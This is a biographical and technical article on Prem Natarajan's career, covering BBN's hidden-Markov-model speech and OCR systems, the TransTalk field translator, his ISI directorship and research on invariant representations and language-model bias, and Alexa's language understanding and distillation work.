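# Prem Natarajan: career and research at BBN, USC, Amazon Alexa and Capital One

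## Education, and speech and text recognition at BBN until 2013

Premkumar (Prem) Natarajan is an electrical engineer who has worked since the 1990s on machines that turn speech, print and handwriting into text and then act on it. He spent 17 years at BBN Technologies, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and left in 2013 to direct the Information Sciences Institute (ISI), a computing research centre of the University of Southern California (USC). Cohen (2022), in *USC Viterbi Researchers Named 2023 IEEE Fellows*, says he was its director from 2013 to 2020. In 2018 he joined Amazon, where he led language understanding for the voice assistant Alexa and later the whole Alexa AI organisation. Since 2023 he has been chief scientist and head of enterprise AI at the American bank Capital One. Nearly all his technical papers have several authors, and much of the public information about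 his own contribution comes from his employers.

### From Pune to Tufts

Natarajan grew up in a Tamil family in the western Indian state of Maharashtra. His friends spoke Marathi, his school required Hindi, and his teachers taught in English. In *Making Magic With Gen AI*, an MIT Sloan Management Review podcast interview from his Capital One years, he recalled wondering as a child why word order differed between languages, with "come here" in one and "here come" in another. He did not yet know that linguistics was a subject, and he first wanted a career in law.

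He took his first degree, in electrical engineering, at Pune University, then a master's and a doctorate in the same subject at Tufts University in Massachusetts. During a summer internship in graduate school he worked on offline handwriting recognition, in which the machine gets only an image of the finished writing and no record of how the pen moved. He says this revived his earlier interest in language. He tells this story in hindsight, but he was already telling it before the age of large language models. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Moving ISI to New Levels of Excellence*, which marked his arrival there in 2013, traces his work to the four languages and to a flashlight he made in fourth grade from a camphor tin, a spring and a bulb.

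### BBN and DARPA

Leo Beranek and Richard Bolt, professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded BBN as an acoustics consultancy in 1948. Robert Newman, the N in the name, joined them soon after. The firm moved into computing and in 1969 delivered the first message-switching machines for the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. It had also long worked on speech recognition by the time Natarajan arrived, around 1996.

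BBN changed hands several times while he was there. The telephone company GTE bought it in 1997, GTE merged into Verizon in 2000, private investors and BBN's own managers bought it in 2004, and the defence contractor Raytheon acquired it in October 2009. The affiliations on his papers changed accordingly, from "GTE Internetworking" to "Verizon" to BBN alone to "Raytheon BBN Technologies". The article by the USC Information Sciences Institute wrongly credits him with 17 years at Raytheon, which owned BBN for less than four of those years. The press release that USC Viterbi (2013), the university's engineering school, put out on his first day correctly gives 17 years at BBN.

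DARPA, the research funding agency of the US Defense Department, provided much of the money for BBN's research. In speech translation, it funded several competing teams at once and had outsiders measure their progress. Speech Technology's *Defense Agency Concludes Field Tests for Auto-Translators* describes TRANSTAC, a programme for portable translators that ran in year-long phases with a test every six months. In one July round, US Marines and speakers of Iraqi Arabic tried prototypes from six teams, including BBN, IBM and USC. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, ran the tests at its Maryland campus and scored recognition, translation, resistance to noise, the user interface and performance on small hardware. Regular outside testing of this kind is probably one reason BBN's papers report so many error rates.

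### One recogniser for sound and print

BBN's researchers used the company's existing speech recogniser, Byblos, for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text into machine-readable characters. Speech unfolds through time, whereas a page is two-dimensional, so they treated position along a line of text as if it were time. In *A Robust, Language-Independent OCR System*, Lu, Bazzi and colleagues ran Byblos on scanned pages without modifying it, apart from the stages that clean up and measure the image. Natarajan is the fifth of the paper's six authors, and the idea seems to predate his involvement, since the paper cites a 1994 paper on handwriting and a 1996 paper on print that his BBN colleagues had written without him.

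The software first rotates the page until its lines are level and finds the top and bottom of each line. It then cuts each line into narrow vertical slices. Each slice is about a fifteenth as wide as the line is high, overlaps the next by two-thirds of its width, and is divided into 20 cells from top to bottom. The software measures how much of each cell is black, how the blackness changes from cell to cell and from slice to slice, and which way the ink slopes. This produces 80 numbers per slice, which a standard statistical technique condenses to 15. The line becomes a sequence of measurements, X = x₁, x₂, … x_T, just as a recording becomes a sequence of measurements of short stretches of sound. Lu and colleagues deliberately left out detectors for curves, dots and other pieces of letters so that the measurements would not tie the system to one script.

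Next comes the hidden Markov model, a statistical model that explains a sequence of measurements by a sequence of unseen states. In speech the states are parts of a phoneme, a basic unit of sound; in print they are parts of a letter, from its leading edge to its trailing edge. BBN gave every character 14 states. Each state carries a probability distribution over the 15 numbers, so that a state in the middle of an "o" gives high probability to slices with ink at the top and bottom and white in between. From one slice to the next the model can stay in the same state, move on, or skip ahead, which lets a single model fit wide and narrow versions of a letter. Character models strung together make a model of a word, and word models strung together make a model of a line. For a candidate text W, the probability of the measurements is a sum over all the state paths S that W allows:

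P(X | W) = Σ_S Π_t P(s_t | s_t−1) · P(x_t | s_t)

In the formula, each slice depends only on the current state. This assumption is false because a pen stroke runs through many slices in a row. Lu and colleagues added the slopes and the slice-to-slice changes partly to compensate.

Training requires images of lines and the text of each line, but nobody has to mark where one letter stops and the next begins. This was a large part of the method's appeal for Arabic, whose letters join up in print, because cutting words into letters beforehand introduces errors. The training algorithm starts with rough models, calculates how probable each matching of slices to states is, uses those probabilities to re-estimate the models, and repeats.

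To read a new line, the recogniser searches for the text that is most probable given the measurements. By Bayes' rule, P(W | X) = P(X | W) · P(W) / P(X). The denominator is the same for every candidate text and drops out, so the answer is the W that maximises

P(X | W) · P(W)

P(W) comes from a language model, which assigns probabilities to sequences of words or characters. BBN estimated its language models from the frequencies of single words, pairs and triples in text. Because this didn't require images, BBN could use far more text than its scanned pages contained.

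An example with invented numbers shows what the second factor does. Suppose a smudged page contains the phrase "the history of modern art", and the "r" and "n" in "modern" have run together and look like an "m".

| Reading of the smudged word | Fit to the image, P(X given W) | Probability in that place, P(W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| modem | 0.006 | 0.00001 | 0.00000006 |
| modern | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.000008 |

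Based on the ink alone, "modem" is the more likely reading, by three to two. But "modern" is 200 times as probable between "history of" and "art", so multiplying the two ratios makes "modern" about 133 times as likely overall. If somebody really had written about the history of modem art, the recogniser would wrongly change "modem" to "modern", even though the ink favoured the correct word.

A single trained neural network has since replaced the separate acoustic, pronunciation and language models that *A study of transformer-based end-to-end speech recognition system for Kazakh language* describes as the older standard. In the MIT Sloan Management Review interview, Natarajan counts hidden Markov models among AI's earlier turning points and says speech recognition has become so ordinary that people hardly think of it as AI.

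### Print and handwriting

BBN measured text recognition by character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra characters against the true text. Lu and colleagues trained an Arabic system on 100,000 characters from a DARPA collection of books, magazines, newspapers and computer fonts. Its error rate was 4.7%, which fell to 3.3% when they added a list of 30,000 words. The corresponding English rates, on books, journals and magazines, were 2.1% and 1.1%. The researchers attributed the higher Arabic error rates to letters that resemble one another and join up, the wider range of fonts in the Arabic collection, and the poorer quality of some of its pages. When they trained and tested on a single newspaper, *An-Nahar*, the Arabic error rate fell to 0.8% without a word list.

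Chinese was harder because the system had to distinguish 3,870 characters instead of about 90, and no affordable collection of real pages would contain them all. The team therefore printed and scanned every character in four fonts. The error rate was at most 0.5% when the system was trained and tested on the same fonts, but 10% when it was trained on three fonts and tested on the fourth. After the researchers added 16,000 characters from the newspaper *People's Daily* to the training data, the error rate on other text from the paper was 1.5%. It was about 1% for characters with more than five real examples in training and 7% for characters with none. The software could fairly be called "language-independent", but its accuracy still depended on having training samples similar to the print it had to read.

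In a test restricted to known words, a system trained on clean scans had an error rate of 0.8% on clean English pages and 5.3% after the researchers faxed them. Training on faxed pages cut the error rate on faxes to 2.2%. The team then borrowed a technique that speech engineers use to adjust to a new speaker. The system recognised each page once, adjusted its models to that page as if the result were right, and recognised it again. This cut the error rate to 1.7%, a proportional improvement close to what BBN was getting by adapting to voices.

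BBN's OCR system had been seriously slow. *Recent Improvements in the BBN OCR System*, by Schwartz, Lu and colleagues, with Natarajan as third author, reports cutting the time per page from half an hour or more to between 30 and 45 seconds. One method was a quick pass with crude seven-state models that shortlisted characters for each position, so the detailed 14-state models had far fewer to compare. On Arabic print, the speed-up raised the error rate only from 0.77% to 0.94%. The team also moved to a richer kind of statistical model, which may have mattered more. With six times as much English training text, the new models' error rate fell from 2.1% to 1.2%, while the old models' rate stayed at 2.1%.

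Natarajan was the first author of the papers that followed. *Multilingual machine printed OCR* (Natarajan, 2001) is the journal account of the Arabic, English and Chinese work. *The BBN Byblos Hindi OCR system* (Natarajan, Decerbo and MacRostie, 2005) extended the system to Hindi, after BBN had already adapted it to Pashto and Japanese. It reports 1.0% character errors on computer-generated page images, an easier test than real documents. Natarajan returned to handwriting, the subject of his student internship, in *Multi-lingual Offline Handwriting Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* (Natarajan, Saleem and colleagues, 2008). The chapter extends the method for print to handwriting in English, Chinese and Arabic, again using Byblos for training and recognition, and presents its experiments as a first demonstration that the approach is viable.

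### Translating speech in the field

Natarajan worked on speech translation as well as recognition. *Design for a Speech-to-Speech Translator for Field Use* (Stallard, Natarajan and colleagues, 2002) proposed a handheld device that would direct the dialogue, for use by American soldiers and aid workers abroad. *The BBN 2007 Displayless English/Iraqi Speech-to-Speech Translation System* (Stallard, Choi and colleagues, 2007), which Natarajan co-wrote, described a translator without a screen for checkpoints and surveys of municipal services. BBN called the product TransTalk. It converted English speech to text, translated the text and spoke the translation aloud, then handled the reply the same way. Nextgov's *BBN field tests portable translator* (2008) reported that the company had sent a few units to Iraq. The engineering society IEEE later made Natarajan a Fellow for contributions that included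 spoken language translation.

*The BBN TransTalk Speech-to-Speech Translation System*, a chapter by Stallard and eight co-authors including Natarajan, describes how the team worked with little data for several of the languages. For Pashto it had 34 hours of training speech, and the word error rate was 45.2% even after native speakers had written out the pronunciation of all 10,000 words in the vocabulary. Such dictionaries are expensive, and the usual shortcut was to let the letters of a word stand for its sounds. This works imperfectly in Arabic script, which mostly omits short vowels, and it gave an error rate of 47.3%. The team then wrote out pronunciations for only the 1,000 most common words and had software learn spelling-to-sound rules from them, which gave 45.7%, half a percentage point worse than the full handmade dictionary.

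In the government's live tests, bilingual judges counted how many utterances were successfully conveyed in ten minutes of conversation, giving half marks for partial success. For recorded speech, annotators compared the number of small units of meaning, such as "car" or "door", that were conveyed with the number that were not.

| Test | Language and hardware | Utterances conveyed per ten minutes (from English / into English) | Units of meaning right for each one wrong (from English / into English) |
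|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Iraqi Arabic, laptop | 22 / 28 | 7.3 / 5.6 |
| June 2009 | Dari, very small PC | 13 / 14 | 3.5 / 1.6 |
| April 2010 | Pashto, smartphone | 19 / 30 | 4.2 / 3.0 |
| August 2010 | Dari, smartphone | 15 / 25 | 3.3 / 1.5 |

BBN reports first place on most of these measures and second on the rest. Even so, the top-ranked system could make many errors. In August 2010, TransTalk came first in translating recorded Dari into English with odds of 1.5, meaning it lost or mistranslated two in every five units of meaning. The languages and hardware changed from test to test, so the table cannot show whether the system was improving.

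Because errors were that frequent, users needed a way to catch them. TransTalk read the recognised English back to the soldier, who could press a button and start again if it was wrong. This check could not catch sentences that were recognised correctly but mistranslated, so the team tested an alternative on 779 English utterances from a NIST trial in June 2008. The alternative translated the Arabic output back into English for the soldier to judge. About 17% of the original translations had lost some meaning. If users tolerated eight bad translations in every hundred they accepted, they would discard 14% of the good ones with back-translation and 17% with the read-back. On a combined score that penalised bad acceptances more heavily, the read-back was slightly ahead at most settings. Human raters stood in for soldiers in this test because a live comparison would have cost too much.

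### Call centres and the "cognitive burden"

BBN also sold speech recognition to businesses. Natarajan, Prasad and colleagues (2002), in *Speech-enabled natural language call routing*, presented the BBN Call Director, which let telephone callers say what they needed in their own words. A speech recogniser turned the speech into text, and a statistical model assigned it a topic, which determined where the call went. On real traffic at a customer's call centre, the researchers found that the system could cut misrouted calls by 28%, saving two to four minutes on each of those calls. At that rate, a centre that misroutes 200 calls in a thousand would still misroute 144. Speech Technology's *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing* estimates that each misrouted call wastes one to three minutes, as an agent has to work out that the call belongs elsewhere and the caller has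 to wait on hold again and repeat the problem.

In a 2023 Capital One interview, *Announcing new Chief Scientist & Head of Enterprise AI*, Natarajan traced his main design rule to this period. He said that call-centre systems of the early 2000s had taught him that technology should "progressively reduce the cognitive burden on human users by shifting it to the system", and added that badly designed "intelligent" systems still do the opposite. The 2002 paper measures benefit in saved agent labour, with possible savings of millions of dollars a year for large call centres, and does not count the caller's effort. Sending a call straight to the right desk serves both aims, but a company can also save labour by making callers do more of the work themselves, which is the failure he warned about in 2023.

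BBN's speech translator, TransTalk, was designed on the principle that complexity belongs inside the system and the user has more important things to do. A soldier who interrupted the translator could start talking at once, even if some of its components were still processing the previous sentence. Stallard and his co-authors had the software store the incoming speech until the components caught up, although a beep to signal that the machine was ready would have been simpler. The interface had only two buttons, labelled "YOU" and "HIM".

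At BBN, Natarajan managed research on speech and text recognition as well as doing it. According to USC Viterbi, he was deputy manager of the speech and language processing department, then principal scientist and finally executive vice president. Nextgov identified him as a BBN vice president in 2008. According to WINStep Forward's *Prem Natarajan*, he ran the Speech, Language, and Multimedia business unit in his last post at the company. He held four patents when he took over at USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) on 1 July 2013.

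## Directing the Information Sciences Institute and research at USC

Natarajan took over the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) in July 2013. The institute is part of USC's engineering school and gets most of its money from US federal agencies. It began in 1972 as a spin-off from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Ballon (2017), in *Better Than Ever*, credits its researchers with helping to design the early internet's protocols and with inventing the domain name system, which lets people type a name instead of a numerical address. By Natarajan's time the institute also worked on quantum computing, computer security, medical data, small satellites and chip fabrication, and most of this work had little to do with speech and text recognition.

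The executive director leads the institute's technical, strategic and operational work, according to Information Sciences Institute's *Annual Report 2015-2016* (2016). Individual scientists win and run most of the projects. Information Sciences Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2018) lists about 40 new awards with their principal investigators, and Natarajan led three of them. He was also a research professor of computer science and vice dean, later senior vice dean, of the engineering school. USC Information Sciences Institute reported that when he arrived, he wanted the institute to become a leader in social media technology, multimedia processing and technology for education. He also hoped to do more in his old subjects, document processing and handwriting recognition.

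### Growth, and the date he left

Craig Knoblock, who succeeded him, wrote in the 2018 report that Natarajan had added 75 full-time staff and doctoral students in five years and significantly raised research funding. The figure of 75 is plausible, since USC Viterbi put the institute at more than 350 people on Natarajan's first day and Knoblock put it at more than 400 in 2018. However, a biography from Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, calls it a 300-person organisation.

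The funding is harder to follow because the institute published a different measure almost every year. Its annual budget was $73.3 million in 2015. Research awards passed $100 million in 2016, according to Ballon. In the Information Sciences Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2017), Natarajan reported overall funding of $104.5 million for the year to June 2017 and said it had never before exceeded $100 million. New awards in 2018 totaled $75 million. The institute may spend an award over several years, so a single big contract can make one year look exceptional. In 2016 IARPA, the research funding agency of the US intelligence services, awarded $30.9 million to a project led by John Damoulakis for tools to inspect computer chips for defects.

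Budget and overall funding are more comparable, and the rise between 2015 and 2017 was probably real. It lasted into the year after Natarajan left, for which the Information Sciences Institute's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) gives research funding of $108.8 million. But dozens of principal investigators brought in that money, and the totals don't show how much of the increase was due to him.

Natarajan's role is clearer in the new office at Waltham, outside Boston, which opened in February 2017 with six senior researchers and one visitor. He told Ballon that he hoped to have 15 senior researchers there within four years. By 2019 the office had a research staff of 22. Natarajan had studied at Tufts and worked at BBN, both nearby, and he considered the area a good place to recruit. Elizabeth Boschee, who soon became the office's director, had been a lead scientist at BBN.

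In autumn 2015 Michael Keston, an entrepreneur who had taught real estate development at USC, and his wife Linda gave the institute its first philanthropic gift, an endowment for the directorship. Natarajan became the first Michael Keston Executive Director early in 2016. He used the endowment to start a lecture series, a programme for visiting researchers and a research grant. In 2017 the grant supported a public map of internet outages and a robot that travels through water mains looking for damage. The title goes with the post, so Knoblock held it after him, and the Information Sciences Institute's *Executive Leadership* lists Stephen Crago as the current interim holder.

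Natarajan also founded the USC Computing Forum, which brought academics together with companies, investors and government. Its charter members and sponsors were Amazon, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, SAP and California Resources Corporation. More than 100 people came to its first symposium, "AI in Life", on 17 May 2018. Natarajan went on leave the next month and joined Amazon that year.

Natarajan's leave explains the conflicting dates for his directorship. WINStep Forward and USC's engineering school both list him as director from 2013 to 2020, but he ran the institute for only five of those years. His leave was to last two years from June 2018, and Knoblock immediately became interim director. Bhagi, in *Craig Knoblock Named Michael Keston Executive Director*, reports that the university extended Knoblock's appointment from 1 July 2020, about when the leave would have ended.

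### Faces, forged images and forecasts

Natarajan was the founding director of ISI's Center for Vision, Image, Speech and Text Analytics (VISTA), with Wael AbdAlmageed and Scott Miller as co-directors. A VentureBeat biography credits him with leading research for DARPA and IARPA on face recognition, OCR, natural language processing, media forensics and forecasting. The institute's lists of grants and papers support this, but they also show that he shared much of the leadership.

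The VISTA team worked for IARPA's Janus programme on recognising faces in photographs and video taken in uncontrolled settings, where people may turn away from the camera. Natarajan was the last author of a 2016 paper on recognising faces in different poses, after Iacopo Masi, Stephen Rawls and Gérard Medioni. On another paper that year about the same problem, AbdAlmageed was first author and Natarajan tenth. The institute credits AbdAlmageed with significant contributions to the proposals that won the Janus funding and a DARPA grant for detecting forged media.

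That DARPA grant, worth more than $8.3 million, paid for DiSPARITY, a project to detect manipulated images and video automatically. Natarajan and AbdAlmageed led it, with partners at the universities of Naples and Erlangen-Nuremberg. In 2017 the two men and their students Ayush Jaiswal and Ekraam Sabir published a method that examines an image together with its text, since a genuine photograph can mislead if it has a false caption. By 2019, after Natarajan had left, VISTA researchers had built a detector for deepfakes (videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's) and passed it to news and entertainment organisations.

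Natarajan and Aram Galstyan led a forecasting project called SAFE, which received $6 million for its first phase and could receive $12 million in all. Researchers from ISI, Harvard, Northeastern and Virginia Tech were to estimate the probability of future events, such as terrorist attacks, from signals intelligence. Natarajan also continued his work on text recognition. In 2017 he, Huaigu Cao and Stephen Rawls described a system for reading 1990 US census forms. It used a neural network instead of BBN's hidden Markov models, but still needed a separate language model to estimate how likely each reading was.

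The 2018 report lists seven doctoral students under his supervision. Two of them, Jaiswal and Emily Sheng, were first authors on papers that show the kind of research he supervised at ISI.

### Training a network to ignore what does not matter

*Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (2018), by Jaiswal, Yue Wu, AbdAlmageed and Natarajan, dealt with a common fault in neural networks. If a network learns to name people from photographs, and most of the training pictures of one woman are lit from the left, it may treat that lighting as a sign of her and fail to recognise her when the light comes from the right. Lighting is a "nuisance factor" here, meaning that it changes the image but is irrelevant to the answer. Earlier methods could train a network to disregard lighting, but only after somebody had realised that lighting mattered and labelled it in every picture. The new method did not need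 these labels.

The method starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns an image x into a list of numbers and divides that list into two parts, e₁ and e₂. A second network, the predictor, must identify the person from e₁ alone. A third, the decoder, must reconstruct the original image from e₂ and a copy of e₁ with some of its numbers randomly deleted.

The predictor receives only e₁, so e₁ must contain whatever identifies the person. The direction of the light doesn't help the predictor, but the decoder needs it to redraw the picture, so the best place for it is e₂, which reaches the decoder undamaged. Without the random deletions from e₁, the encoder could put the entire image there and leave e₂ empty, and both tasks would still succeed.

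This arrangement alone does not prevent the encoder from storing the lighting in both parts. The researchers therefore added two more networks, called disentanglers. One learns to predict e₂ from e₁, and the other learns to predict e₁ from e₂. The encoder is their adversary: its training rewards it for producing parts from which the disentanglers predict badly. The researchers updated the disentanglers five times for every update of the other networks, so that the encoder always faced competent opponents. The main networks are trained to minimise a weighted sum of three penalties:

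L = α · L_pred + β · L_dec + γ · L_dis

L_pred is the error in naming the person, L_dec is the error in redrawing the image, and L_dis is high when e₁ and e₂ contain a lot of information about each other. The researchers set α to 100, β to 0.1 and γ to 1. If β is too small, nothing in training removes lighting information from e₁. If β is too large, training prioritizes redrawing, and information about identity starts to move into e₂ as well.

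The team compared its method with Controllable Adversarial Invariance (CAI), a 2017 method that does use labels for the nuisance factor. They checked whether the network gave the right answer and whether a classifier could still work out the nuisance factor from e₁, which ideally it could not.

| Test | Right answers, new method / CAI | Nuisance factor recovered, new method / CAI |
|---|---|---|
| Faces under five kinds of lighting | 95% / 89% | 24% / 57% |
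| Chairs seen from new angles | 74% / 68% | 34% / 69% |
| Rotated handwritten digits | 97.7% / 95.8% | 33.8% / 38.4% |

Random guessing among five kinds of lighting would be right 20% of the time, so e₁ contained almost no information about the lighting. That information was in e₂, from which a classifier identified the lighting 89% of the time. The separation was less complete for the digits. There were also five rotation angles, and a classifier still identified the angle from e₁ a third of the time.

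The researchers also tested the digit networks on rotations steeper than any in training. At 55 degrees, the new method classified 85.6% of digits correctly, against 82.6% for both CAI and an ordinary network. They then thinned or thickened the strokes, which had not been done in training. CAI did worse than the ordinary network in all four stroke tests. With the thickest strokes, CAI classified 51.9% of digits correctly, the ordinary network 53.4% and the new method 60.6%. Training a network to ignore one labelled factor had apparently made it more sensitive to an unlabelled one, which is a good reason to train without such labels.

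These experiments were small, with networks of one to three layers and a face network trained on 190 photographs of 38 people, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Adversarial training also has a weakness, because a disentangler that predicts poorly may miss information about the nuisance factor that the encoding still contains. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) instead uses a direct mathematical limit on how much of that information the encoding can carry. It reports results that match or beat those of adversarial methods, but the method needs labels for the nuisance factor.

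The method of Jaiswal and colleagues removes only information that is useless for the prediction, so it does not make a system fair, as they pointed out. If a network predicts people's savings, and older people in the data have saved more, age is useful and will stay in e₁. To remove it, somebody has to decide that age should not count and label it, even if the predictions become less accurate. The team planned to add this option, and *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (2019), which DARPA funded under the same agreement, took up the idea.

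### Measuring prejudice in generated text

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) measured how language models wrote about different groups of people. Natarajan was the third of its four authors, alongside Sheng, Kai-Wei Chang of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Nanyun Peng of ISI. He was already on leave when it appeared, and most of his own public remarks on bias date from his years at Amazon.

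The researchers wrote ten sentence openings and had the models complete them. Five were about occupation, such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ earned money by", and five were about respect, such as "XYZ was known for". They replaced XYZ with the woman, the man, the Black person, the White person, the gay person or the straight person. One version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continued "The Black man worked as" with "a pimp for 15 years". For the White man, it produced a list of jobs that began with police officer and judge and ended with president of the United States.

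Researchers usually scored such text with sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative the wording is. Two popular sentiment programs rated the sentence about the pimp as neutral. Sheng and colleagues therefore introduced "regard", which rates how a sentence makes most people think of the person or group it mentions. The sentence "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard. The reverse is true of "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone".

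Three people rated each of 360 generated sentences for both sentiment and regard. The researchers had replaced the name of the group in each sentence with "XYZ" so that the raters' views of the group would not affect their scores. The raters agreed reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.80 for regard and 0.76 for sentiment. Sentiment and regard had a correlation of 0.95 in sentences about respect but only 0.70 in sentences about occupation, because job descriptions tend to use neutral words even when people look down on the job.

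The team then trained a classifier to rate regard automatically and applied it to 500 sentences for each group and type of opening. With both types of opening, GPT-2 produced more negative sentences about Black people than about White people, and more about gay people than about straight people. It was more negative about men in sentences about respect, but more negative about women in sentences about occupation, where "prostitute" appeared often. An older Google language model showed smaller differences between the groups. Sentiment scores generally pointed in the same direction as regard but understated the gaps.

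The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The classifier was trained on only 212 sentences and correctly labeled about 79% of a 30-sentence test set, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. Regard also depends on existing social attitudes, since a job counts against someone only if most people think badly of it. That suits a study of how text affects a group's reputation, but the same text would score differently if public opinion changed.

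GPT-2 continued whatever text it received. Developers now train their models further to follow instructions and avoid insulting people, so the openings from 2019 would reveal much less today. Subtler tests still found bias in these newer models. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models using word associations and choices between people in everyday decisions. They found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, including links between race and criminality and between gender and science, even though such models can pass explicit tests for prejudice. Newer models have since replaced those eight, so their results don't establish how strong the stereotypes are in the leading systems of late 2026.

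## Language understanding and fairness work at Amazon Alexa, 2018 to 2023

Natarajan left the university because he thought the most important advances in AI would now come from companies. He told VentureBeat in 2023 that leading AI work had been moving towards industry each year. Companies had large amounts of data from search, social media and online shopping, and the computing power to use it. He went to Amazon "to take a peek into what's going on" and stayed for five years.

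### His post, and Rohit Prasad's

In June 2020, Natarajan was vice president of natural understanding in Alexa AI, according to Amazon Science's *Alexa & Friends features Prem Natarajan*. A 2022 speaker page from MIT Technology Review calls him vice president of Alexa AI and head of natural-language understanding, which turns the words of a request into a meaning that a machine can act on. VentureBeat's 2023 article describes him as leading the Alexa AI organisation for all five years, which probably overstates his early role. Another VentureBeat biography lists his responsibilities as dialogue, language understanding and working out which person, place or product a user means, but not speech recognition, which he had worked on at BBN.

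Alexa's head scientist was Rohit Prasad, who had written the 2002 call-routing paper with Natarajan at BBN. Voicebot's *Rohit Prasad Amazon VP and Head Scientist for Alexa AI* (2021) reports that Prasad spent nearly 14 years at BBN, joined the Alexa team in 2013, before the product launched, and became head scientist in 2016. He had been deputy manager of BBN's speech, language and multimedia unit, according to Aspen Ideas, and Natarajan ran that unit in his last post at BBN. At Amazon, Prasad had directed work on language understanding and on recognising speech from across a room, so his remit was wider than Natarajan's.

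Pradeep Natarajan, a different researcher, also worked at Alexa AI. He joined in November 2018, worked on computer vision and large language models, and is the subject of Amazon's *Alexa & Friends features Pradeep Natarajan, Alexa AI principal applied scientist*. He and Prem Natarajan coauthored one of the papers described below.

### From a spoken request to an action

When somebody says, "Alexa, play Harry Potter," one model detects the wake word and determines whether the person is talking to the device. A speech recogniser then turns the sound into text. From that text, language understanding chooses a domain, such as video or audiobooks, and an intent within that domain, which is the action the user wants, here playing something. It also fills the slots, which are the details the action needs. The only slot here is the title, and its value is "harry potter".

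Those two words could refer to any of several films or books, so entity resolution matches them to a particular item in a catalogue. Alexa then plays the item, and a speech synthesiser produces any spoken reply.

Sarikaya (2022), then director of applied science for Alexa AI, used the request "play Hunger Games" in a lecture to show how errors can arise at different stages. Language understanding failed if Alexa chose video when the user wanted the audiobook, but the error came later if Alexa correctly chose video and then played the wrong film. Context can help, because the request is more likely to mean the film if the device has a screen. An error at one stage can also cause later stages to fail. When the speech recogniser mistranscribed a request to open a garage door, entity resolution failed too, although it processed the text it received correctly. Sarikaya's team therefore trained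 a model to find the first stage with an unrecoverable error, and it was nearly as accurate as human annotators.

Intents and slots were a deliberately simple format. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) compares an intent to a function in a program and the slots to the values passed to it. Outside developers used the format to write "skills", or voice applications for Alexa, and there were more than 25,000 of them by November 2017. In *Introduction to the Alexa Prize Proceedings*, Natarajan (2019) praised the toolkit for letting developers build skills without any experience of speech recognition or language understanding. Because a skill received only the intent and the slots, Amazon could also replace the models that produced them without asking thousands of developers to change their software.

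### Learning from people who try again

Improving these models usually meant paying people to transcribe and label requests. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) described a cheaper source of corrections. If Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and finds no such band, some users give up, but others repeat themselves more clearly until Alexa hears "play imagine dragons". The clearer request shows what they meant the first time. Natarajan is not an author, but the paper describes a central part of how Alexa's language understanding improved in his time.

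The researchers took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and grouped requests that came within 45 seconds of each other. They converted each request into its domain, intent and slots, so that asking to "play" or "put on" the same album counted as one interpretation. They counted a group as a failure if it ended with the user telling Alexa to stop or giving up after Alexa apologised, and as a success otherwise.

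The logs then gave the probability that any interpretation would lead to any other. Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* uses the example of customers who want the album *Despicable Me*, which Alexa hears as "stickable me". Call the first wrong interpretation A. From A, a quarter of attempts produced A again, a quarter produced a second wrong interpretation, B, a quarter produced a third, C, and a quarter ended in failure. B and C were always followed by the correct interpretation, D. The probability r of getting from A to D is therefore

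r = ¼r + ¼ + ¼, which gives r = ⅔

The system scores D by multiplying this figure by the probability that D succeeds. (If users can return to an interpretation several times, it adds up the probabilities of a user being there after one step, two steps and so on.) If D always succeeds, its score is two-thirds. Acting on A never succeeded, so the system learns to replace A with D immediately, and the next customer doesn't have to repeat the request.

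The live product looked up each recognised sentence in a table of corrections before passing it to language understanding. Amazon updated the table daily and removed corrections that did significantly worse than leaving the request alone. Alexa did not ask users to confirm a correction, because asking would have been a nuisance. In tests on customers, the method cut failures by more than 30% among the requests it rewrote, and it made about 12 good corrections for every bad one. Sarikaya gave a ratio of 8.5 to one in 2022.

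If many people who can't get Alexa to play an obscure song give up and ask for the same hit, the system may wrongly learn that the obscure title means the hit. Corrections also affect the evidence for later ones, because once Alexa has replaced a request, the user is reacting to the replacement. A model that ignores this will misjudge both the original request and the replacement. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) proposed tracking how each replacement performed and reported that this reduced failures by up to 31%.

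### The Alexa Teacher Model

By 2022 it was clear that larger language models understood text better, but very large ones are too slow for a voice assistant, which has to answer almost at once. *Alexa Teacher Model* (FitzGerald, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with distillation, which means training a small, fast model to imitate a large one. Natarajan is listed last among the paper's 41 authors, a position that often goes to the head of a group. Stephen Rawls, who had worked with him on the census-form reader at ISI, is also an author.

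The team trained large "teacher" models with between 700 million and 9.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The models first learned by filling in missing words in public text in 12 languages. The team rewrote 70% of this text to match a speech recogniser's output, so that "7:30AM" became "seven thirty a. m.". A second round of training used about 50 million examples, most of them anonymised requests to Alexa, which tend to be short and ungrammatical.

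The small "student" model learned from the same exercise but had two targets: the missing word and the teacher's opinion of every word that might have filled the gap. If the text is "set an alarm for seven ___" and the missing word is "thirty", the teacher might give "thirty" a probability of 50%, "fifteen" 20% and "purple" almost nothing. The student learns from this that "fifteen" was a reasonable guess and "purple" was not, which the correct answer alone would not have told it. The researchers gave the two targets equal weight, so training minimised

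L = −log q(w) − Σ_v p(v) · log q(v)

where w is the missing word, v runs over all the words in the vocabulary, and p and q are the probabilities given by the teacher and the student.

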